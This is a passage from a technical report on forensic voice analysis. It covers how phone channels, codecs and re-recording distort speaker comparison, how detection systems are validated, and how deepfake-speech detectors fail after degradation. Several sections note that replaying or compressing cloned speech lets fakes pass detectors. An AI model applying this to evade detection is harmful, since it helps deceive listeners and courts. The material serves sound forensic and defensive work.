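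Kinoshita and Osanai recorded 306 Japanese men simultaneously through a microphone and over a mobile network, and found no such general rise. The average change in the first formant ranged from −3.6% to +0.9%, depending on the vowel. Only the fourth formant moved consistently, falling by 3.0% to 7.6%. The size and direction of the changes also varied greatly among speakers, so an analyst can't correct one man's measurements by subtracting the network's average effect.

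The effect on speaker comparison can be severe. In *The individual and the system*, Hughes, Harrison and colleagues (2018) compared 97 young Englishmen using the first three formants. The known speaker's recording was always of studio quality, while the other recording came in four versions containing the same speech. Their results include the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), which measures the quality of a set of likelihood ratios (LRs). A Cllr of 0 is perfect, and a Cllr of 1 is no better than always answering LR = 1.

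| Version of the disputed recording | EER | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Studio | 10.33% | 0.37 |
| Landline | 25.95% | 0.73 |
| Simulated mobile, 12.2 kbit/s | 31.71% | 0.81 |
| Simulated mobile, 4.75 kbit/s | 31.99% | 0.83 |

Hughes and colleagues mostly blame the mismatch between the two recordings. Cutting the mobile bit rate by more than half made little difference, and an earlier study had found that mobile coding could improve results when applied to both recordings. That improvement doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the system in that study may not have been using all the information in the clean recordings.

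Neither better settings nor human supervision overcame the effects of mobile transmission on formant measurements. Hughes, Harrison and colleagues, in *Effects of Formant Analysis Settings and Channel Mismatch*, tried 50 combinations of settings in each condition. The best gave an equal error rate (EER) of 7.9% on studio recordings, but with the low-bit-rate mobile recordings the EER stayed between 29.2% and 33.1%. Zhang, Morrison and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of telephone transmission on the performance of formant-trajectory-based forensic voice comparison*, had people supervise the formant measurements for 60 Chinese women. Whenever a mobile phone was involved, these measurements did not meaningfully improve an automatic system that used the overall shape of the spectrum.

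Pitch survives much better, according to *Impact of the GSM mobile phone network on the speech signal*. But in the earlier experiment, pitch barely helped to distinguish real voices from cloned ones, while the resonances of one vowel separated them well. A feature that identifies a clone in a studio recording may therefore be among those that a phone network distorts most.

### What to measure on the file

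Morrison and colleagues suggest four simple properties for judging how closely test recordings match the recording in a case. An analyst can measure all four on the kitchen recording, but each has pitfalls.

| Property | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Find the frequency above which the speech fades out | Kitchen noise can fill the band that the app's codec emptied |
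| Signal-to-noise ratio | Compare the power during speech with the power during pauses | Noise suppression mutes the pauses, so the ratio looks too good |
| Net duration of speech | Add up the stretches in which the disputed voice is talking | Echo blurs the ends of words into the pauses |
| Earlier compression | Look for holes in the spectrum and values clustered at rounding steps | Re-recording blurs the clusters, and the second phone's codec adds its own |

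A recording's sampling rate is a poor guide to its bandwidth. If even the "s" sounds in a 48 kHz file have no energy above 8 kHz, the speech has probably been through a narrower channel, whether or not there is noise above that frequency.

The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is 10 log<sub>10</sub>(speech power ÷ noise power). The noise continues while the person speaks, so the analyst should first subtract the noise power from the power measured during speech. If the power is 11 during speech and 1 during pauses, the speech alone has a power of 10 and the ratio is 10 dB.

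The net duration of the whole file may be irrelevant if the dispute concerns one sentence. A disputed sentence that runs from 0:12 to 0:19 might contain only five seconds of speech.

Traces of earlier compression reveal only part of a file's history. In *Information Theoretical Limit of Media Forensics*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2016) calculated how many rounds of JPEG compression an investigator could expect to count without error. The limit was four with one set of features and a test collection of fewer than 20,000 images. For the kitchen recording, the analyst may have to ask the people involved which app they used and how often they forwarded the message.

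### What processing cannot restore

An analyst can partly undo some changes. If someone still has both phones, the analyst can measure which frequencies the loudspeaker and microphone weaken, then boost those frequencies in the recording. Boosting them also raises the noise there, so this only works where the speech still stands out from the noise. Software can also reduce echo if it estimates the room's response well.

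Enhancement software cannot recover frequencies above the channel's cut-off, values that a codec rounded to zero, packets that never arrived or details that a neural codec replaced. It can fill the gaps with plausible sound, but that sound comes from the software's training rather than the original event. Cleaning a recording may still help a detector that performs poorly on noisy audio by making the remaining evidence easier to use. If the cleaning tool is a neural generator, it may leave synthesis traces on a human voice, so the analyst should also run the detector on the untouched file and keep both results.

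Finding an earlier copy of a recording is more useful than enhancing a later one. If the kitchen recording derives only from the voice message, the data-processing inequality guarantees that it contains no more evidence about the voice's origin than the message did. The message has not been through the loudspeaker, the room, the microphone or the second phone's codec, so it may still have a watermark that the re-recording lost.

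## Validating a method for the conditions of the case

After describing the kitchen recording, the analyst has to find out how well a detector works on recordings like it. Forensic speaker comparison has a procedure for this, which grew out of a long dispute over a method that nobody had properly tested.

### From voiceprints to measured systems

In the 1960s, some examiners began comparing the voices in two recordings by eye. They printed spectrograms of words that occurred in both, showing how the sound's energy varied with frequency and time, and judged from experience whether the differences were too large for one speaker. As Morrison and Enzinger recount, some advocates claimed near-perfect accuracy without good evidence. The name "voiceprint" also suggested a false parallel with fingerprints, because a finger's ridges stay much the same while a word sounds slightly different every time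 someone says it.

At the request of the Acoustical Society of America, some of its members reviewed the practice of identifying speakers from spectrograms in *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms* (Denes, Bolt and colleagues, 1970). After looking at newer experiments, members of the same group again concluded in *Speaker identification by speech spectrograms* (Bolt, Cooper and colleagues, 1973) that nobody had scientifically established how reliable the method was under practical conditions.

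In 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study of voice identification, and a committee of eight experts reported in 1979. Koenig, an FBI special agent, summarized the report for the bureau's *Law Enforcement Bulletin*. The committee found that error rates varied widely with the voices, the recording conditions, the equipment, the examiner's skill and what the examiner knew about the case. Researchers had measured error rates for only a few of the combinations of these conditions that occur in real cases. The committee took no position on whether courts should hear such evidence, but it urged "great caution".

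According to Morrison and Thompson's *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, the FBI then stopped using spectrograms in court. It kept using them in investigations until 2011, when it switched to automatic systems.

From about 2000, more researchers began replacing the examiner's judgement with acoustic measurements and statistical models that output a likelihood ratio (LR). These systems are much easier to test, because software can compare thousands of pairs of recordings from known speakers. They can also be more accurate than people. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reported on a study in which one such system outperformed all 226 listeners on recordings that imitated those in a real case.

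The older methods are still common. In a 2016 INTERPOL survey, 21 of the 44 police agencies that could compare speakers used spectrograms, and 20 used automatic systems under human supervision. Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, estimates that only a minority of practitioners use systems based on measurements, report numerical likelihood ratios, and test those systems under casework conditions. So the procedure below is a standard that part of the field has set for itself, and many examiners do not follow it.

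### The 2021 consensus as a procedure

The 2021 consensus by Morrison and colleagues sets out how to decide whether a system is good enough to use in a particular case. It has 13 authors and seven further supporters, including scientists from police and government laboratories, statisticians and a prosecutor's office. The organizers chose whom to invite, and the document covers only systems that output numerical likelihood ratios, so it does not represent the views of examiners who work by ear.

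Its recommendations amount to seven steps:

1. State the propositions and the relevant population, meaning the people from whom the disputed speaker would have come if he were not the known speaker.
2. Describe the conditions of both recordings. These include noise, echo, codecs and the amount of speech, but also speaking style, emotion and the time between the recordings.
3. Collect recordings of people from that population under those conditions. In each test pair, one recording should resemble the disputed one and the other should resemble the known speaker's.
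4. Keep the speakers used for testing separate from those used to train or calibrate the system.
5. Run the system on same-speaker and different-speaker pairs without telling it which are which.
6. Check the calibration, using the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) and a Tippett plot, a graph of all the LRs from the test.
7. Compare the recordings in the case, and check that the resulting LR is within the range of the test results or just beyond it.

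Practitioners should stop before the seventh step if they cannot get adequate data or if the test shows poor calibration.

Choosing the wrong population can produce a high but meaningless likelihood ratio (LR). In an example from Morrison and Enzinger, the disputed speaker and the known speaker are both men with an average pitch of about 120 Hz, which is ordinary for a man. If the practitioner compares them with a sample of women, that pitch looks rare and the LR comes out high. But this LR is for whether the defendant or some woman was speaking, which is irrelevant because the disputed speaker is a man.

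Separate test speakers matter because a system does better on voices that were used to build it, and the voices in the case were not. If there are too few speakers to divide into two groups, a practitioner can use cross-validation. To calibrate the score from comparing speaker A with speaker B, the practitioner sets aside every score that involves A or B, fits the calibration to the rest, and repeats this for each pair.

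The consensus sets no minimum standard of accuracy beyond a Cllr below 1, the value for a system that always outputs an LR of 1, because a weak LR is still useful if it is well calibrated. Three independent pieces of evidence with an LR of 3 each have a combined LR of 27, provided they address the same propositions. The seventh step is a check for implausibly strong LRs. If the test LRs ranged from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case produced an LR of 10,000, the practitioner should suspect a mistake, such as test data that do not match the case.

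### Validating in advance or for one case

A laboratory can validate a system in advance, under conditions it expects to meet, and keep the reports on file. When a case arrives, the practitioner looks for a report with a similar population and similar recordings, or estimates the system's performance from several reports whose conditions bracket those of the case. If no report is close enough, the practitioner has to gather new data and validate the system for that case.

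Advance validation is quicker, but conditions vary so much that a laboratory can't cover them all. Klug, Jessen and colleagues write that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office has validated its automatic approach for only a limited share of the scenarios common in its cases. A laboratory can't substitute a published figure for its own validation either. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* collected 95 Cllr values and found that they varied considerably within every forensic field, including speaker recognition.

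### Ten systems under the conditions of one case

Cllr values from different studies are hard to compare because the recordings differ. Morrison and Enzinger (2016) therefore released a common set of recordings that imitated a real case and invited laboratories to test their systems on it. *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems* describes this exercise, called forensic_eval_01.

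The disputed recording in that case was a landline call with background office noise, saved in a compressed format. It contained 46 seconds of speech from a man with an Australian accent. The known recording was an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. The test set had 223 recordings of 61 men, from which laboratories could make 111 same-speaker and 6,720 different-speaker comparisons. Another 423 recordings, of 105 men, were available for training.

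Morrison and Enzinger (2019) compare the best version of each of the ten participating systems in the conclusion to *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems*. The oldest systems use Gaussian mixtures, which describe the sounds in a recording statistically. I-vector systems summarize a recording as a fixed-length list of numbers, and x-vector systems use a neural network to produce that list.

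| System | Technology | EER | Cllr | Cllr with ideal calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batvox 3.1 | Gaussian mixture | 12.6% | 0.593 | 0.396 |
| Microsoft toolbox | Gaussian mixture | 13.9% | 0.576 | 0.444 |
| Microsoft toolbox | i-vector | 8.5% | 0.449 | 0.301 |
| Batvox 4.1 | i-vector | 9.6% | 0.365 | 0.317 |
| Phonexia XL3 | i-vector with neural network | 6.6% | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Nuance 9.2 | i-vector | 4.7% | 0.285 | 0.161 |
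| VOCALISE 2017B | i-vector | 7.0% | 0.267 | 0.239 |
| Nuance 11.1 | i-vector with neural network | 3.1% | 0.255 | 0.124 |
| VOCALISE 2019A | x-vector | 5.3% | 0.246 | 0.189 |
| Phonexia BETA4 | x-vector | 2.2% | 0.208 | 0.098 |

The last column gives the Cllr with the calibration fitted to the test answers themselves. No practitioner could do that in a case, but it separates poor calibration from a poor ability to tell speakers apart. Nuance 9.2 told speakers apart better than VOCALISE 2017B, with an EER of 4.7% against 7.0%, but its LRs were slightly worse because it was less well calibrated. Even for the best system, calibration error accounted for about half of the Cllr. Phonexia's own method of adjusting scores caused some of that error.

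Systems adapted to the case's recordings did better than those trained only on other material, and they improved further with more case-specific data. Morrison and Enzinger warn that these rankings apply only to one set of conditions. Developers may also have since replaced even the newest systems in the table.

### From the benchmark to a real case

E³FS³, a later system whose development Aston University leads, had a Cllr of 0.208 on these recordings, equal to the best of the ten. In *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022) describe how they then validated it for a real case involving women with Australian accents who had rung call centres from mobile phones.

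The team first asked the suppliers how they had stored the recordings. Most of the known-speaker files had once been encoded with the G.723.1 codec, although they were now in a different format. To imitate this history, the team took clean recordings of other women and passed each one through a mobile codec, a landline codec and then the call centre's storage codecs. The software picked one of the mobile codec's eight bit rates at random for each recording. Random choice is a sensible way to treat any detail of a channel that an analyst can't discover.

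Weber and colleagues first tested the system on recordings of men. If the results had been poor, they could have changed the system before seeing the women's recordings used in the final test. They did not need to. The table gives the range of Cllr values across three chains of codecs.

| Disputed speech | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.374–0.456 | 0.330–0.376 |
| 10 seconds | 0.238–0.349 | 0.156–0.253 |
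| 30 seconds | 0.122–0.150 | 0.085–0.097 |
| 90 seconds | 0.081–0.095 | 0.054–0.084 |

The amount of speech mattered far more than the choice of codecs. If a case has only five seconds of speech, validating the method on 30-second recordings would make it look much better than it is. Validating it on men's voices would also give too favourable a picture if the speaker is a woman, because the error measure Cllr was lower for men in 29 of the 30 combinations of duration and codecs that Weber and colleagues tried. They could not tell whether the cause was the training data, the larger test set for women or something in the voices.

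The men's results also show that a benchmark score is a poor guide to performance in another case. With 45 seconds of speech, close to the length in forensic_eval_01, the same system had a Cllr between 0.057 and 0.118, compared with 0.208 on that benchmark, probably because the call-centre recordings were cleaner.

### The 2017 New South Wales case

In a New South Wales case, a practitioner skipped these steps. The practitioner compared the caller's voice on an emergency call, made from a mobile phone wedged under a mattress, with a known speaker's call from a jail. The jail call had echo and loud background voices and was saved as an MP3. Because the number of speakers on the emergency call was in dispute, the practitioner reported a separate likelihood ratio for each of 63 utterances. The ratios ranged from 1.6 to 5.5, so all 63 favoured the known speaker.

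In *The impact in forensic voice comparison of lack of calibration*, Morrison (2017) criticized two of the practitioner's choices in that report. First, the practitioner built the model of the known speaker from the noisy jail call, but built the model of other men from recordings of 71 men wearing headset microphones in good conditions. The emergency call might therefore resemble one model more than the other because of recording quality alone. Second, the practitioner reported raw scores as LRs without calibrating them.

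Morrison rebuilt the system and tested four versions on the forensic_eval_01 recordings, cut into pieces as long as the average utterance in the case.

| Cllr | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Other men recorded in high quality | 0.957 (as in the case) | 0.877 |
| Other men recorded like the known speaker | 0.952 | 0.674 |

The version from the case was almost useless because nearly all its LRs were slightly above 1, whether or not the two speakers were the same man. A stranger's voice could have produced a similar set, so the 63 results in favour of the known speaker may have reflected the system's bias. Matching the recordings improved the system's ability to tell speakers apart, but barely affected the Cllr until Morrison also calibrated the scores.

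Morrison had no recordings that imitated a phone under a mattress or a call from a jail, so the test can't show what the LRs in the case should have been. The case ended in a plea deal before he ran the test. He led the 2021 consensus, helped organize forensic_eval_01 and runs a forensic consultancy, so much of the support for this approach comes from one group of researchers. The ten systems in forensic_eval_01 are a partial exception, because several other laboratories ran them.

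### Who decides whether the data match

The procedure's weak point is that someone has to decide, without a formula, whether the test recordings are similar enough to those in the case. A critic could say that the consensus only moves the subjective judgement from the conclusion to the choice of data.

The consensus is that this decision is subjective and that practitioners should say so in court. Morrison's 2022 article defends the use of judgement here on the grounds that a practitioner who chooses the data before analysing the recordings in the case can't know which way the choice will push the result, and that software does most of the remaining work. Practitioners should also describe their data and report any measurements of how far the data differ from the case. A second expert can then disagree, as happened in New South Wales, where the practitioner supplied enough detail for Morrison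 to rebuild the system.

This addresses the worry about bias well but does little about honest mistakes. The New South Wales practitioner may have chosen the headset recordings in good faith. When it is unclear which data fit best, a practitioner can repeat the validation with each plausible set. If the LR hardly changes, the choice was unimportant, but if it changes a lot, the report should give the range.

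The defence also fails if the analyst already knows the answer. Anyone can upload a suspicious clip to a free detector, and an analyst who has seen the score may favour test data that agree with it. A colleague who has not heard the clip could instead use a written description of it to choose the data. Weber and colleagues took similar care in their case by having one practitioner mark the relevant speech in the disputed recordings and another mark it in the known recordings. A third practitioner checked both sets, waiting two months between them.

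### Building test files for the kitchen recording

Most steps of the consensus also apply to a provenance check. The analyst has already set the main propositions for the kitchen recording, and the table lists the remaining steps, adapted for such a check.

| | Speaker comparison | Kitchen recording |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant population | People who could have been speaking instead | Generators that someone could have used to imitate the politician by the date of the message |
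| Conditions | Those of the disputed and known recordings | The app's codec, the loudspeaker, the kitchen and the second phone |
| Test items | Same-speaker and different-speaker pairs | Genuine and synthetic recordings of the politician |
| Kept separate | Speakers used for training and testing | Generators and recording sessions used for training and testing |

The analyst must be sure where the genuine recordings came from. Recordings made before convincing voice cloning existed are safe, but the politician's voice may have aged since. Recent interviews are closer in time to the disputed speech, and a broadcaster may be able to vouch for them. However, files from broadcast archives have already been through a broadcaster's codec, and a detector could wrongly treat traces of that codec as a sign of genuine speech. The analyst should ask for the original studio files or put the synthetic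 speech through the same codec first.

For the synthetic recordings, the analyst can clone the politician's voice with several tools. Some should generate speech from text, and others should convert another person's speech into the politician's voice. The sentences should be about as long as the disputed one. The analyst should also note each tool's version, date and settings, because the developer may later change or withdraw the tool.

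Every file then has to go through the same channel:

1. Send it through the messaging app between phones of the right models. If nobody knows how often people forwarded the message, choose the number of forwards at random for each file.
2. Play it in the same kitchen, or a similar one, on the same kind of phone, and record it on the second phone. Neri and Virtanen's detectors did well in simulated rooms and badly in real ones, so a simulation alone is risky.
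3. Play genuine and synthetic files in a random order. Otherwise, if the fridge switches on halfway through, it might hum only behind the synthetic ones.
4. Give the files neutral names, and have a colleague keep the list of which are synthetic until the detector has scored them all.

A large number of files can make a validation seem stronger than it is. A thousand clips from five generators still represent only five generators, and fifty clips from one interview share the same microphone and the same state of the politician's voice. Adding another generator or session is usually better than cutting the existing recordings into more pieces.

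### Where generators differ from speakers

A collection of synthetic speech goes out of date faster than a collection of human voices, which stays useful for years, because generators change within months. The two generators in the Czech study were no more than about two years apart, which is how long forensic_eval_01 accepted entries, yet the examiners missed far more of the newer one's sentences. A library of validation reports for synthetic speech would need to add new generators continually, and each report should carry a date.

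The analyst also rarely knows which generator to test. A practitioner comparing speakers can record a hundred men from the relevant population and expect them to represent the rest fairly well. Generators are far fewer and differ greatly, and some are private or modified versions that no analyst can obtain. A forger can try several generators and keep a clip that a public detector fails to flag.

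One way to estimate the effect is to leave out each generator in turn, as speaker comparison does with speakers. The analyst trains or calibrates the detector without that generator's speech, then tests the detector on it. In this made-up example, the detector also flags 8% of genuine recordings after they are re-recorded in the kitchen.

| Generator left out | Synthetic recordings flagged | LR for a flag | LR for no flag |
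|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 11 | 0.13 |
| B | 84% | 10.5 | 0.17 |
| C | 80% | 10 | 0.22 |
| D | 76% | 9.5 | 0.26 |
| E | 12% | 1.5 | 0.96 |

If *w*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that a forger would have used generator *g*, *t*<sub>g</sub> the share of its recordings that the detector flags and *f* the false positive rate, then

LR for a flag = Σ<sub>g</sub> *w*<sub>g</sub>*t*<sub>g</sub> / *f*.

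With equal weights, the average true positive rate is 68% and the likelihood ratio (LR) is 8.5. If E is the most popular tool and gets half the weight, the LR falls to 5.9. The weights are part of the proposition, so the analyst should state and justify them. The date of the message rules out any tool that did not yet exist.

The problem is smaller for a watermark, because the proposition concerns a specific provider and the analyst can usually make marked test files with that provider's own tool. However, the provider may have changed the watermark in an update since the disputed clip was made.

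Genuine recordings can put an upper limit on the likelihood ratio (LR) for a passive detector's flag, even when the generator is unknown. A detector can flag at most 100% of a generator's recordings, so the LR can't exceed 1/*f*, where *f* is the false positive rate. If *f* is 8%, the limit is 12.5, whatever the generator. The analyst needs enough genuine recordings to estimate *f*. A detector with a true false positive rate of 10% would flag none of 30 independent genuine recordings about 4% of the time, so a test with that result gives little support for an LR much above 10.

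A missing flag is harder to interpret. It would be moderate evidence of human speech if the alternative were one of generators A to D, but almost no evidence if the alternative were E. An unknown generator could behave like A to D or like E. Unless other evidence points to a particular tool, the analyst should not count a missing flag in favour of a human speaker.

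## Testing detectors of synthetic speech after degradation

The analyst now has test files for the kitchen case and needs a detector to run on them. Published experiments show which kinds of degradation reduce detectors' accuracy the most, and whether a detector is more likely to miss fakes or to flag genuine speech, but they can't replace testing on these files.

### How a detector turns sound into a score

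Most recent detectors resemble the one in *Teffic-Audio* (2026), a report by a group called the Amphion Team. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each short stretch of the waveform into 1,024 numbers. Its developers have already trained it on a large amount of unlabelled speech, so it represents general features of speech before anyone trains it on fakes.
2. A pooling layer combines these numbers into one summary of the recording, giving some moments more weight than others.
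3. A classifier, a much smaller network, converts the summary into a score between 0 and 1.

Developers then either train the whole chain on labelled genuine and synthetic speech, or freeze the encoder and train only the classifier. AASIST, the detector that relied on clean silences, can also serve as the classifier behind a pretrained encoder. The Amphion Team used equal numbers of genuine and synthetic recordings in each round of training, so even prior odds between the two are built into its scores.

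### Re-recording

One detailed test of re-recording uses ReplayDF, a dataset that Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) present in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*. They played speech and re-recorded it using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The 132.5 hours of recordings cover six European languages. Half of the recordings are genuine speech, and the rest are from four text-to-speech models.

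All six public detectors that Müller and colleagues tested did worse on the re-recorded speech. The equal error rate (EER) of the best, W2V2-AASIST, rose from 10.6% to 24.8%, and the other five ended between 37.3% and 49.5%, where 50% is guessing. Müller and colleagues then retrained W2V2-AASIST on five datasets. The best version, trained on ODSS, had an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recordings.

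They also tested this version with its threshold fixed at 0.5, which shows the direction of the errors.

| Correct decisions | Original files | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes from Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| Fakes from VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Fakes from XTTS v1.1 | 100% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| Fakes from XTTS v2 | 100% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine speech | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

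Re-recording made nearly half of the fakes pass as genuine but had almost no effect on the results for genuine speech. The detector apparently relied on traces that playback removes, and it accepted recordings that lacked them. A flag from this detector would still be useful evidence that the kitchen recording was fake, but the absence of a flag would be only weak evidence that it was genuine.

For the defence shown in the last column, the researchers altered the training speech with room impulse responses measured in the ReplayDF set-ups. This reduced the EER on re-recordings from 18.2% to about 11%. The test favoured the detector because its training used responses from the same rooms and devices, but it still missed about a third of the fakes.

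Müller and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from the filtering and echo that a room adds. Background noise doesn't explain it, because when they added noise to the original files, at signal-to-noise ratios between 15 and 40 dB, detection of each generator's fakes changed by at most 3.1 percentage points. In many kitchens, however, the ratio is below 15 dB, so the result doesn't show that noise is harmless there.

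Detectors can look much more robust when playback is simulated. In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detectors*, Li, Chen and Wei (2025) tested ten detectors against 16 kinds of corruption, and simulated replay seriously harmed only one detector. The simulation may have been too mild, as simulated rooms were in an earlier test. The detectors may also have done well because they were trained and tested on the same speaker and generators.

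For *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft had 80 people act out genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre. At a false positive rate of 1%, their preferred detector caught 88.2% of the synthetic voices that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, trained a network to recognize separately whether speech is synthetic and whether someone has replayed it. They used *EchoFake* (2025), a dataset whose training recordings come from two playback devices, two recording devices and two rooms. On its harder test set, which adds an unfamiliar room, the network's EER was 3.05%, compared with 11.86% for an earlier detector, but how much of an improvement this is depends on what the developers counted as a fake.

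But this EER treats replayed genuine speech as an attack, which suits a bank that wants to reject any recording of a customer's voice. In the kitchen case, everyone already knows that the message was played aloud, and the question is whether the voice was human. The F1 scores are the relevant figures here. F1 combines the share of a class that a detector finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct, and a perfect score is 100%. The F1 score was 61% for replayed genuine speech and 69% for replayed fakes. On ReplayDF, without further training, the scores were only 38% and 40%.

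### Codecs, calls and lost packets

Shi and colleagues found that compressing speech with six codecs raised the EER of three detectors by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and that packet loss generally raised it further. The increase disappeared almost completely when they trained detectors on speech that had been through the same codecs and packet losses.

Real calling services also suppress noise, cancel echo and adjust the volume, and outsiders don't know exactly how. For *RTCFake* (2026), Xue, Yi and colleagues sent genuine and synthetic speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other services. A detector trained on speech that had not been through any of them had an EER of 5.4% on similar speech. Its EER on the received calls averaged 13.8% and ranged from 6.8% to 20.4% depending on the service. Testing a detector on compressed speech in general is therefore not enough to establish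 how well it works on a particular service.

Xue and colleagues also tested eight detectors trained on public datasets, which had average EERs between 34% and 49% on the calls. These detectors already had EERs between 30% and 51% before transmission, so most of their errors came from something other than the calling services, perhaps unfamiliar generators.

Neural codecs can impair detection more than ordinary ones, depending on the codec and the detector. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed genuine and synthetic speech through seven neural codecs. The table gives EERs for four of their detectors on the ASVspoof 2019 test set.

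| Compression | AASIST | XLS-R-SLS | XLS-R-2B | PCL-NET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| MP3, AAC or Opus, 96 kbit/s | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| MP3, AAC or Opus, 24 kbit/s | 2.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| MP3, AAC or Opus, 12 kbit/s | 13.1% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 3.1% |
| DAC | 1.6% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| Mimi | 3.0% | 1.1% | 30.0% | 2.7% |
| Higgs V2 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 30.0% | 3.1% |
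| SpeechTokenizer | 5.1% | 3.2% | 38.6% | 4.2% |
| BigCodec | 8.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% | 5.7% |
| SNAC | 12.0% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 5.9% |
| WavTokenizer | 18.2% | 18.6% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

Ordinary compression at 12 kbit/s raised the error rates of AASIST and XLS-R-SLS more than the average neural codec did. XLS-R-2B tied with XLS-R-SLS for the lowest error rate on uncompressed speech, but neural codecs raised its error rate far more than those of the other detectors. On another test set, its equal error rate rose from 1% to an average of 51%.

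Its training probably explains this. Examples from speech generators that use neural codecs can be hard to obtain, so some developers pass human speech through a codec and label the result as fake. This teaches a detector to recognize traces of the codec, which no longer separate genuine from synthetic recordings when both have been through one. The researchers developed PCL-NET to try to fix this problem.

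### Noise and missing frequencies

Li and colleagues found that most of the ten detectors they tested worked well in moderate noise but much worse in heavy noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. Detectors with large pretrained encoders were generally the most robust.

Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, mixed recordings with household, office and traffic noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 35 dB down to −5 dB, and compared frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning lowered the EER by about 10 to 15 percentage points between 10 dB and 0 dB, and made less difference in less noisy recordings. Detectors with frozen encoders often mistook noisy genuine speech for fakes, the opposite of what happened in ReplayDF.

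A detector's accuracy can depend as much on which frequencies survive as on the noise. Li and colleagues removed either the high or the low frequencies from their recordings. Two older detectors relied mainly on high frequencies and did badly without them. Several detectors with pretrained encoders, including Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, coped better with that loss but did badly without the low frequencies. If the kitchen recording has little sound above 4 kHz, the analyst has reason to avoid a detector that relies on high frequencies, however accurate it is on clean speech.

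A recording's sound quality poorly predicts whether a detector will work on it. In Li and colleagues' tests, small changes in pitch or speed, and compression that left the speech sounding clear, caused some of the largest losses in accuracy. An echo with a delay of 0.1 seconds reduced Wav2Vec2's accuracy to 56%.

### Why some detectors accept fakes and others reject genuine speech

Whether a detector misses fakes or flags genuine speech depends largely on its training data. The ODSS version of W2V2-AASIST accepted re-recorded fakes. Müller and colleagues report that detectors trained on older collections, such as ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild, can instead flag everything in ReplayDF, including the genuine speech. In these older collections, the noise differs between genuine and fake recordings, so a detector can do well in training by treating poor sound quality as a sign of fakery. Researchers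 call this shortcut learning, because the detector learns a feature that happens to correlate with the label rather than the trace left by speech synthesis.

Overall accuracy can hide whether a detector is missing synthetic speech or flagging genuine speech. Half of ReplayDF is genuine, so a detector that labels every file genuine and one that labels every file synthetic both score 50%. The analyst has to look at the results for genuine and synthetic files separately.

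The known links between training data and errors are these:

| Training data | Likely error after degradation |
|---|---|
| Fakes that nobody has re-recorded | Re-recorded fakes pass as genuine |
| Genuine and fake speech with different noise | The detector flags poor recordings of real people |
| Human speech rebuilt by a neural codec and labelled as fake | The detector flags human speech that an app has compressed with such a codec |
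| Noisy speech, with the encoder frozen | The detector flags genuine speech in heavy noise |

The evidence for the third row is less direct than for the others. Abdullah and colleagues report EERs rather than false positive rates at a fixed threshold. Their results show that codec-trained detectors stop separating genuine from synthetic speech, but not how many genuine speakers such a detector would wrongly flag. The prediction is still plausible, and easy to check with genuine recordings.

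Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) warn that a sensitive detector might also mistake the traces of real-time noise suppression for manipulation. *AUDDT*, their collection of 31 datasets for testing detectors, includes denoised recordings of real people so that developers can check for this error.

Developers can remove some shortcuts, but the detector may then score worse on benchmarks. Delgado and colleagues cut the silences out of all their recordings. Their detector then had an EER of 5.1% on ASVspoof 2019, where other detectors achieve 1% or less. But its EER on a later ASVspoof test was almost the same with and without silences in the original files (6.4% and 6.5%). Background noise that fills the pauses, such as the hum of a fridge, should therefore affect a detector like this less.

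Speech rebuilt by neural codecs is difficult for detectors partly because it is unclear whether to label it genuine or fake. *Teffic-Audio* was trained on a dataset that labels human speech rebuilt by such codecs as fake. Its developers also applied the neural codec Encodec to random training recordings without changing their labels, so some codec-processed human speech was labelled genuine. An analyst who finds that an app uses a neural codec should therefore ask how a detector's developers labelled such speech, or test the detector with known human recordings.

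### What training on degraded speech gains

Developers mostly defend against degradation by adding it to their training data, a practice called augmentation. *Teffic-Audio* applied one or two random changes to half of its training recordings. The possible changes included room echo, noise, competing speech, music, small pitch shifts, filters, brief gaps, packet loss and nine codecs. A related method, RawBoost, adds artificial channel distortion and noise. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a detector trained with RawBoost had an EER between 0.83% and 0.94% across several audio formats and compression levels.

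Training on real recordings from the channel can help even more. In *Domain Adaptation for Deepfake Audio Detection under Degraded Channel Conditions*, Tsutsumi, Gotoh and colleagues (2026) tested 11 voice-cloning systems in phone calls, Telegram calls and face-to-face interviews. Existing detectors had EERs close to 50%. Adding speech from these conditions to the original training data brought the EER below 2% for cloning systems already in that data, and helped markedly with others.

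| Degradation | EER before | EER after | What training and test shared |
|---|---|---|---|
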